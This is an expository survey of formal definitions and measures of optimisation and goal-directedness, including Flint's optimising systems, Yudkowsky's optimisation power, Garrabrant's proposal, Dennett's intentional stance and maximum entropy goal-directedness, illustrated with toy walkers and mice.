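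Kosoy is right about this, but the overlap is also useful, because anyone measuring how strongly a system tends toward a target set can borrow methods such as basin stability. Whether to call every attractor an optimiser is a harder question. *Defining optimization*, from the Dovetail research group, accepts that we should. The group admits that simple systems with attractors are boring examples, since people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. It proposes to look for what is interesting in a narrower class, agents, instead of changing the definition to exclude the ball. This seems more sensible, since attempts to exclude the ball have fared badly.

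Kosoy also argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system in the basin, the system will by definition still reach the target set. If the perturbation pushes the system out, the definition doesn't require it to do so. This argument is valid for a system whose future depends only on its present state.

The clause about perturbations still adds something if "basin" means the range of places where one might start the system. Imagine a marble dropped into a wide funnel, which feeds it onto a narrow rail leading to a cup. The marble reaches the cup from anywhere in the funnel, but a slight nudge on the rail sends it to the floor. A program that corrects its estimate at every step can recover from a perturbation, and the clause distinguishes it from the marble. A single perturbation is also easier to survive than a series of them. A ball kicked every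 second may stay in the valley without ever settling at the bottom.

Krakovna and Kumar avoid the issue by treating later disturbances as part of the starting conditions. In the Game of Life, for example, the starting board can include a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps. The template for T does the same, since a future includes any disturbances that occur in it. Krakovna and Kumar accept that some interventions from outside the grid probably have no equivalent inside it.

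Kosoy's most important objection is that the definition leaves out learning. On Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any universe in a whole class toward an outcome, without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, bacteria count as optimising for infection and runaway global warming counts as optimising for higher temperatures. Both are dangerous, but they call for very different solutions from a dangerous AI. Flint says that agents are a narrower class than optimising systems and gives the tree as an example of the difference, but Kosoy complains that Flint doesn't explain what the difference is.

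Widening the range of futures can provide part of what Kosoy wants. Suppose the walker's controls are reversed on half of all lines, so that trying to step right moves it left. With 16 starting cells, 16 food cells and two kinds of line, there are 512 futures. The seeker still reaches the food in all 256 ordinary futures, but on the reversed lines it succeeds only in the 16 where it starts on the food, for a total of 272. A learner that reverses its rule as soon as a step fails to bring it closer succeeds in all 512, if each run lasts 16 steps instead of 15. To succeed everywhere in this range, a walker has to respond to evidence about which kind of line it is on. But Flint's definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so Kosoy's objection still applies to the definition as written.

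### Solutions with no path through time

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that Flint's definition requires time, because the system must start outside the target set and later enter it. But a program could find the lowest point of a curve with algebra, by working out a formula for the slope and solving for where the slope is zero. Such a program seems to optimise, yet it never has an estimate that it could improve or that anybody could overwrite.

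One possible reply is that the computer's memory does change over time, but accepting this would make the definition of optimisation too broad. The place where the program writes its answer could contain anything before the program runs, and it contains the right answer afterwards. But a program that sets a variable to zero also takes that variable from any possible value to a single one, and few people would call that significant optimisation.

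Flint also asked why requiring time should count against the definition. Wentworth answered that the mathematical problem of finding the x that maximises f(x) does not involve time, so it would be surprising if a definition of optimisation had to. A system might also test many options in parallel and pick the best one, with no option improving along the way. Another reader suggested using "maximise" for finding the best value by any means and "optimise" for improving on an initial state step by step. In those terms, the program that uses algebra maximises but does not optimise.

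The general template for T handles these cases more easily than Flint's definition does. If each future contains a different equation, and the target set contains the correct answer for each future, then a program that solves them all by algebra has a T of 1, even if it cannot recover from interference halfway through. Flint's definition therefore describes a narrower property, which is still worth naming.

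Wentworth also noticed that the two kinds of method often occur together. A program for solving quadratic equations may use algebra for most of the work and call an iterative routine only to find a square root. Flint's test would detect an optimising system inside the program, but that system's target would be the square root, not the solution to the equation. Wentworth thinks a lot of reasoning works like this, so giving the smaller optimisers in an AI the right targets might not ensure that the AI as a whole pursues the right targets.

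### How small is a small target set?

The definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but Flint doesn't say how to measure the size of either. Krakovna and Kumar list several ways to measure size in the Game of Life. One could count the boards in the set, count the live cells on those boards, measure how much space the live cells take up, or find the length of the shortest computer program that describes the set. They found no clearly correct choice and left the question open.

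The result of counting configurations depends on what the description includes. The right-mover's basin has 16 configurations and its target set has one. Now suppose the right-mover carries ten switches, each of which can start on or off, and turns them all off with its first step. The switches can be set in 1,024 ways, so the basin now has 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 configurations. The target set, with the walker in cell 15 and every switch off, still has one. By this measure the right-mover has become a far stronger optimiser, although it is no better at getting to cell 15.

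The problem is worse for real physical systems, which Flint insists on describing down to the arrangement of their atoms. An exact state of a closed system specifies the position and momentum of every particle. In classical mechanics, a set of such states keeps the same volume as the states evolve. So if every state in the basin has reached the target set by some moment, the target set must be at least as large as the basin. By this measure, no closed system is an optimising system. The ball seems to be an exception only because we ignore the ground, whose atoms can absorb the ball's energy as heat in an enormous number of ways.

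Flint's discussion of the tree has the same problem. Flint says that the arrangements of atoms that make up a full-grown tree are a tiny share of all possible arrangements. But most possible arrangements are a thin gas, from which no tree will grow, so they aren't in the basin. The full-grown trees should be compared with the arrangements that contain a seed or a young tree and everything it needs to grow, and there is no reason to think that these are more numerous.

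The natural remedy is to describe the system in less detail, by the position of the ball or the height of the tree, and to measure the sets in those terms. This gives the expected results, but someone has to choose the description. A metal bar whose temperature evens out has a very small target set if we describe it by the temperature at each point, and a very large one if we count arrangements of its atoms. Flint says that the universe as a whole, which is heading for maximum disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimising system because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered. By the same reasoning, the bar could be a weak optimising system or a strong one, depending on how we describe it.

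Kosoy and several other readers would replace the target set with a utility function, so that states could be better or worse instead of just inside or outside the set. This would help with a goal such as travelling as fast as possible, which has no final state to reach. Flint was open to the change but worried that, for any given system, one can always invent a ranking of states that the system moves up. A fixed target set at least makes it clear what counts as recovering from a disturbance.

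## Optimisation measured by how improbable the outcome is

Yudkowsky measures the size of a target by its probability: a target is small if the world would be unlikely to end up in it by default. This approach needs no fixed target set, only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The target is then every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If x is that outcome, its optimisation power is

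$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Two of them are at least as good as the second best, so reaching the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each additional bit halves the default probability of getting an outcome at least that good.

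In its simplest form, the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* counts all outcomes equally. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that if the outcomes include a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break, all ranked below the laws continuing to hold, then everything counts as a superb optimiser. A default distribution avoids this by giving those outcomes almost no probability.

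The scores of independent outcomes add up. If a machine solves an eight-state puzzle twice, it scores 3 bits each time and 6 in total, yet it is no more powerful after the second puzzle than after the first. To describe the machine and not the amount of work it has done, we need an average. The optimisation power of an action a is therefore the expected score of its outcome:

$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x),$$

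where p_a(x) is the probability that the action leads to x. An action that leads to the best or the worst of the eight outcomes with equal probability scores 1.5 bits.

Yudkowsky also treats the score as a measure of how surprising an outcome would be if no optimiser were present, and concludes that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimiser. One commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Suppose any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that there isn't one, even though an outcome at least that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimiser. The objection is right, because weighing the evidence requires comparing the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimiser, and the score gives only part of that comparison.

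### Why utilities give no natural count of bits

A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should presumably count for more if second place is nearly as good as first. A utility function contains this information, but its units are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes none of an agent's choices, even between gambles, so it should not change a measure of optimisation either.

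John Wentworth found a way to get bits out of utilities by using codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes: if outcome x has probability q(x), its description takes −log₂ q(x) bits. Wentworth turns a utility function u into such a distribution by setting q(x) = 2^{u(x)}/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^{u(x)} over all outcomes. The average length of the description after action a is then

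$$\mathbb{E}_a[-\log_2 q(x)] = \log_2 Z - \mathbb{E}_a[u(x)].$$

Since Z does not depend on the action, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the world's description. For somebody who wants a house, the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain one, so building a house shortens the description.

The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it does not help measure optimisation. The number of bits one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities, so it depends on how we scale the utilities. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best outcome saves 2 bits compared with the worst. If we write the same preferences as 0, 10 and 20, it saves 20 bits.

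*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats "optimizing power" as a parameter, k, and has the same difficulty. Its Boltzmann optimiser starts from an initial distribution over states and moves probability toward the more valuable ones as k increases. In a four-state example, the two best states become more probable at k = 1, but only the best does at k = 10. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling k, so k has no meaning until somebody fixes the units of value. One possible solution is to set the units by the smallest difference in utility that still affects the system's choices. MacDermott and colleagues do something like this when they choose the level of rationality that best predicts the system's behaviour.

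*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also discusses a formula that doesn't depend on the units of utility. It measures utility upward from the worst outcome and calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. However, adding a worse outcome that cannot happen changes the score. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. If we add an impossible outcome worth minus a million, the three real outcomes become almost equal in measured utility, and the best scores 1.58 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's measure would give, so the post is mistaken in saying that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low.

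### What a better measure would have to satisfy

*Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up from 2023, lists what a measure based on utilities ought to satisfy. The score may depend on the default distribution, the distribution that results from the action, and the utility function. There are seven requirements:

- Continuity: small changes in any of these produce only small changes in the score.
- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
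- Invariance under translation: so does adding a constant to all of them.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if somebody takes action a with probability λ and action b otherwise, the score is λ times the score of a plus (1 − λ) times the score of b.
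- Interesting and not weird: the measure should offer some insight beyond expected utility, and irrelevant details should not affect it much.

The first six leave very little room. Convex-linearity implies that an action's score is the average of some score attached to each outcome. By strict monotonicity, these outcome scores rank all actions, including gambles, exactly as the utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are just the utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility fixes the constant, which gives

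$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_a[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{default}}[u]\big).$$

The positive factor c may depend on the default distribution and the utilities, but not on the action. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This meets the first six requirements as long as the outcomes are not all equally good, but it only rescales expected utility. It is also weird, because adding an impossible outcome that is bad enough can bring the score as close to zero as we like.

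So the result is less of an impossibility than the post's full title suggests. The post calls it moderately strong evidence, since some subtler choice of c might be illuminating. But including utility functions that rate every outcome equally does lead to a contradiction. If we shrink all the utilities toward zero, invariance under scaling keeps the score the same. At zero, every action has the same expected utility, so the score must be 0, and continuity then implies that it was 0 all along. The continuity requirement therefore has to exclude utility functions that rate every outcome equally.

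Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the requirements, as the earlier example shows, with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 that each have a default probability of one third. An action certain to produce the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits, which violates strict monotonicity. The default distribution averages 0.72 bits when it should score 0. And if the middle outcome's utility rises to 4, the best outcome's score drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58 as soon as the two utilities are equal, so the measure isn't continuous.

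Whether these failures matter depends on what the measure is for. Alex Altair holds that optimisation needs only a ranking of outcomes. Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but a ball rolling downhill doesn't choose between a 70% chance of reaching one place and a 60% chance of reaching another. On this view, there was no reason to expect the measure to agree with expected utility.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the requirements with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity implies that taking it shows more optimisation, although the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. That is reasonable, but it means the requirements concern how much good an action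 does, not how difficult it is.

### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He proposed measuring how much an action disturbs the default and giving credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as much good.

The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If p is the default and q is another distribution, it is D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). For an action a that raises expected utility, the score is

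$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \min_{q\,:\,\mathbb{E}_q[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_a[u]} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would make the achieved distribution as good as the default.

A walker that tosses a coin at the start of each run behaves like the seeker on heads and stays where it is on tails. Staying put reaches the food in 1/16 of futures and seeking always reaches it, so this walker succeeds in 17/32. On Garrabrant's measure, staying put scores 0, but the seeker's score is infinite because the divergence grows without limit as the probability of failure approaches zero. Convex-linearity would require the walker's score to be the average of these two, which is infinite, but its score is 0.74 bits. Because the measure is not convex-linear, it can score only a whole distribution, not a single outcome.

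The proposal has a weird feature, although *Optimisation Measures* describes it as interesting and not obviously weird. Suppose reaching the food is worth 1 and missing it 0, and we add an impossible paradise worth a million. A distribution that gives paradise a probability of one in a million, and otherwise matches the default, has an expected utility of at least 1, as good as the seeker's. It is also an extremely small disturbance, so the seeker's score falls from infinity to almost zero. Using D(q‖p) instead would prevent this, because moving any probability to an impossible outcome would then count as an infinite disturbance. The seeker would score 4 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

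### Many bits and little tendency

If the lottery winner mentioned earlier held one of ten million tickets, the win scores 23 bits, but the winner's T is only one in ten million.

Conversely, T can hide a large improvement. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) considers a component that raises an AI system's probability of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. The component looks useless on a plot of success rates, because the system still fails more than 99.9% of the time. Measured in bits, however, it provides 90 of the 100 bits the system needed to be certain of success.

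In the running example, suppose the only thing that matters is whether a walker ends on the food. With the pebble as the default, the probability of success is 1/16, so ending on the food scores 4 bits. Missing it scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as a miss. In a future where the food is in cell 15, the right-mover and the seeker both score 4 bits, so a single run's score cannot distinguish them.

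Averaging over all 256 futures does. The seeker averages 4 bits. The right-mover scores 4 bits in 16 futures and nothing in the other 240, an average of 0.25. When there are only two grades of outcome, the average is always

$$\text{average OP} = T \times \log_2(1/d),$$

where d is the default probability of success. The first factor measures how reliably the system succeeds and the second how unlikely success was anyway.

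Averaging the bits adds the second factor to T. Suppose a walker only has to end in the same half of the line as the food. The seeker's T is still 1, but a pebble would succeed half the time, so the seeker averages 1 bit instead of 4. Measuring improbability also lets us give credit for near misses. Suppose ending closer to the food is better and the food is in cell 10. The right-mover stops five cells away, and 11 of the 16 cells are at least that close, so it scores 0.54 bits. It would score zero if the target set contained only the food's cell.

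But multiplying the two factors also hides how reliable a system is. A system that succeeds one time in ten at a 40-bit task averages 4 bits, the same as the seeker, which never fails. Anyone who cares about reliability should report T and the default separately.

The pebble also averages 0.25 bits, so the right-mover's score is no improvement. Two other measures avoid this by subtracting the default. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes scoring each environment 1 for success or 0 for failure, subtracting the "triviality" of the goal, and averaging the results. The post leaves open how to measure triviality and says the chance of a random policy reaching the goal is too simple, but that chance is good enough for an illustration. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a set of outcomes that are rare by default but valid, meaning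 they meet some standard for the domain, such as being physically possible or making sense as text. If the set's default probability is δ and the system raises it to P, the score is (P − δ)/δ.

| Score toward the food | Seeker | Right-mover | Pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency, T | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Average optimisation power | 4 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Success minus default | 15/16 | 0 | 0 |
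| Chattopadhyay's score | 15 | 0 | 0 |

All these scores still depend on a range of futures, a weighting, a default and a ranking of outcomes. If the ranking puts cell 15 first instead of the food, the seeker and the right-mover swap scores in every row, so measuring improbability is no better than T at showing which walker has a goal.

### Where the default comes from

Critics of Yudkowsky's measure focus on the default distribution because the score depends heavily on it. Suppose the food is always in cell 15. With a pebble as the default, the right-mover scores 4 bits. If the default is instead that the walker takes some standard action, and that action is stepping right, reaching the food was already certain, so the right-mover scores 0 bits.

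Chattopadhyay's calculation for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed, is a more extreme case. The demon scores about 10³¹⁴⁶ for reducing the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Its success rate can contribute a factor of at most 1, so the score is this large because the default probability of the gas sorting itself is tiny.

The default can also inflate a score without making the task any harder. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the size limit on candidate programs from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the search, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score if every program is equally likely by default. Another reader suggested giving shorter programs more weight, which would solve this problem but require someone to choose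 the weights.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objects that it can be hard to say what the probabilities would be without the agent. This is easier when we are unsure whether an agent is present, because our beliefs then already include the case in which there isn't one. But Herrmann does not think this can define an optimising system. Once we were certain that an optimiser was present, we would have no such case left to compare with, and the system would no longer count as an optimising system.

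### Does the score depend on what the observer knows?

Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that the measure makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. If it measures surprise, learning how an agent works should make its success less surprising and its optimisation power smaller. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm and knew what outcome it would reach would have to say that it was not optimising.

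One reply uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 1/2,048 that the room would be tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Knowing in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't reduce the score, because the default probability is for the room without the robot. The score rises if the observer becomes more confident that the room would have been untidy without the robot.

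This answers the worry about knowing how the agent works, but the measure still depends on the observer, because the 11 bits reflect uncertainty about the room without the robot. The same is true of the walkers. If we know which cell the pebble starts in, its probability of being on the food is 1 or 0. The seeker then scores 0 bits in the 16 futures where it starts on the food and infinitely many in the other 240. The 4 bits come from treating the starting cell as unknown.

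Another reply was to replace the observer's beliefs with an experiment that records what happens in the messy room with the robot, then repeats the same setup without it. But a single trial without the robot only shows whether the room got tidy that time. Finding a frequency such as 1 in 2,048 would take many trials under varied conditions, and deciding how to vary them means choosing a range of futures and a weighting. The experiment makes the score less subjective, but only by relying on the same choices that T requires.

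### Easy ways to reach improbable outcomes

Another objection is that the measure ignores how hard the outcome was to reach. Pressing a button that produces the best possible world is as easy as pressing one that produces a taco, yet the first seems to show vastly more optimisation power. Another commenter imagined telling a village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then bring about far more improbable outcomes than Einstein, without having become any more intelligent.

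The size of the gap between the buttons depends on the default. It is vast if, by default, nobody presses either button and the best possible world is very unlikely. If the default is that somebody presses one of them at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests a version like this, which measures how improbably good a plan's expected utility is compared with all the available plans. This solves the problem with the buttons, but not the one with the bank account. Very few of the things one could type are the password, so somebody who knows it still scores highly, however easily they learned it.

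A task that scores more bits can even be easier. Suppose a program has to output ten million bits with no two neighbours the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. Producing a pleasant song of the same length scores fewer bits because far more sequences qualify, yet it is much harder to program. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for somebody who could only try sequences at random and learn whether each one passed. On this view, difficulty depends on who is searching, and we should build an account of impressive solutions on top of the simpler measure of improbability.

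The measure also doesn't directly count time or resources. A reply in *Can you make sense of Shane Legg's objection, then?* argues that they still affect the score through the outcome. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This argument works when delay causes failure, but if a quick program and a slow one both finish in time, they score the same unless the ranking of outcomes includes the time and resources each used.

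## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

Tendency and optimisation power both measure a system by the outcomes it produces. Other accounts are based on how well we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. On these accounts, a falcon has the goal of catching a pigeon if assuming so lets us predict its turns better than any other method does, whatever is going on in its nervous system.

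### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing works as designed. Anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, it may not work as designed, and we need the physical stance to predict what it will do.

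The intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn. We then predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People routinely use this strategy on each other, and Dennett argues that it also works on many other things. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take your knight if it can see that it would lose a rook by doing so. An electrician explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path.

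Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The strategy can fail, as astrology seems to. If horoscopes predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none.

Dennett also explains why the strategy works. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has no concept of a goal. An Earthling overhears one side of a telephone call, in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks him to buy wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, so the Earthling's success seems miraculous to it. The prediction was safe because the husband would have taken another road if the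 usual one had been closed. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations and variations". The stance is therefore most useful where the system has a strong tendency toward one outcome.

But Dennett gives no formula for how well the strategy must predict, or for comparing it with its rivals.

### Agents and devices

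*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis gives the probability of each output directly from the history of inputs and outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function, and the observer assumes that the system takes the best action for that function at each step, except for occasional errors. Any system can be described either way, so the observer compares which description predicts the system's outputs better.

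A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, picks a move without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. Yet describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

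The observer gives each device a prior weight and averages the probabilities that the devices assigned to the observed outputs. Call this average M_d, and the corresponding average over agents M_g. If the two classes start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent's goal was to reach one particular balloon, which gives four possible goals. For each hypothesis, the table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path. A lower value means a better prediction.

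| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. The slow path is much less efficient but favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and no simple reflex would lead there. The random path shows that the method only compares two descriptions, both of which may be bad. For that path, the method gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but predicting each move with a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis (lower scores are better).

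The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the system seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. The loss was 64.5 for the device hypothesis and 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal, but only 30.3 for an agent that could occasionally switch goals.

The comparison between agents and devices also depends on the priors. In the most general version, the device class includes every computable rule, and each extra bit of program length halves a rule's prior weight. These rules include programs made of a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. That length limits the agent hypothesis's lead, however much evidence accumulates. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. The penalty would apply to planning done by devices but not by agents, so everything may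 start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest squaring the prior weight of each goal, which makes complicated goals less probable. They offer this only as an example, and a different correction would move the boundary between agents and devices.

The two walkers show how much these choices matter. Suppose we watch each of them take 40 steps, 20 with the food on its left and 20 with the food on its right. A device has one unknown probability of stepping right when the food is on the left and another when it is on the right. An agent has a single unknown probability of stepping toward its goal. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the chance of 20 identical steps is 1/21, so each walker's behaviour has probability 1/21 × 1/21 = 1/441 under the device hypothesis. If the food and cell 15 are equally likely goals, the probability under the agent hypothesis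 is ½ × 1/41 = 1/82. The first row of the table follows from these numbers, and the other rows change the hypotheses but keep the walkers the same.

| Hypotheses considered | Seeker is an agent | Right-mover is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals; devices that react to the food | 84% | 84% |
| The food as the only goal; devices that react to the food | 91% | almost 0% |
| Both goals; half the device weight on rules that ignore the food | 91% | 48% |

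The last row matches most people's intuition about the walkers, but this depends on including "step right whatever happens" as a simple device and leaving out "step toward the food", which is hardly more complicated. If we included the second rule with the same weight, the seeker would lose its advantage too.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, without using the rival device. They explain their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is.

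The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese influences which way the mouse moves, and both influence whether it gets the cheese.
2. Pick out the decision, here the mouse's move, and propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Build a family of softened optimal policies. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
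4. Find the member of the family that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour, and subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

Including every level of expected utility avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals. Making the policies otherwise random (entropy is a measure of randomness) avoids building in assumptions about how the mouse makes its mistakes. For a single choice, the softened policies have the form

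$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}},$$

where a is an action, s is the situation, and β measures how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. For a sequence of choices, the utility in the formula also takes account of the softened choices still to come. If A is the set of available actions, the score of a policy π in bits is

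$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log_2\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose the mouse takes the better of its two actions with probability p. The softened policy that predicts this best also takes the better action with probability p, so the score is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A mouse that moves at random has p = 0.5 and scores 0 bits, while one that always moves toward the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit. A mouse that moves toward the cheese nine times in ten (p = 0.9) scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits, which is just over half the maximum.

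MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. They also prove that the score is never negative, is at most log₂|A| bits per decision when there are |A| actions, and is zero when the system's actions cannot affect the utility.

The measure also extends to cases where nobody knows the goal. An investigator might suspect that a content recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The investigator can then try every utility function over those preferences and keep the highest score. A further theorem, on intermediate goals, states that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some earlier variables, the highest score over those variables is at least as high as the highest score over the later outcome. Evidence of a goal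 for next week should therefore already show up in how the system affects the world tomorrow.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, and 30% of the time the wind carries it an extra square upward, toward the cliff. They first scored agents that usually took the best action but sometimes acted at random. Measured against the environment's own reward, the score was 2.4 for agents with a 10% chance of acting at random and 0.2 for those with a 50% chance. (These scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.) When they used a neural network to search for the most predictive utility function, the scores rose to 26.1 for the 10% agents and 2.9 for the 50% agents.

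An agent that always took the best action scored 37.8 on the environment's reward, so a small amount of randomness removed most of the score. This is probably because softened policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the random actions were as frequent beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, an agent can have the goal and still score low because it makes its mistakes in an unexpected way.

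In a second experiment, the agents always acted optimally, but the goal region varied in size. As it grew from one square to four, the scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores mostly fell, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The search for the best utility function gave scores between 32 and 36 for every size. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did. With a single goal square, the search averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. This illustrates MacDermott and colleagues' warning that a neural network may miss the best utility function.

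### Predictable, but not successful

A goal can predict a system's behaviour very well even if the system rarely reaches it. Suppose the mouse always moves toward the cheese, but nine times in ten a trapdoor opens before it gets there. T toward the cheese is 0.1, but the goal still predicts every move, so the mouse scores a full bit.

| Mouse | T toward the cheese | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|
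| Always moves toward the cheese | 1 | 1 bit |
| Does the same, but usually meets a trapdoor | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| Moves toward the cheese nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always moves left, with cheese on both sides | 1 | 0 bits |

The mouse that always moves away from the cheese scores a full bit because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, which would distinguish a mouse that avoids cheese from one that seeks it.

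The walkers remain tied on this measure. The comparison uses only the first step in each of the 225 futures where the walker starts neither in cell 15 nor on the food. If the utility is +1 for stepping closer to a target and −1 for stepping away, each walker scores 1 bit for its own target. Each also steps toward the other's target in 120 of the 225 futures, which scores only 0.003 bits.

Prediction doesn't always separate a system's goals from its competence. *Goal-directedness*, a post from a research project on the concept, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap and dies there. The goal of being in the trap predicts the wasp's flight better than the goal of taking sugar home. Similarly, if a weak chess player usually loses, the goal of losing may fit the results better than the goal of winning. The post suggests including false beliefs and limits on reasoning in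 the explanation. If the wasp overestimates its chances of getting out, the goal of taking sugar home also predicts that it will fly into the trap.

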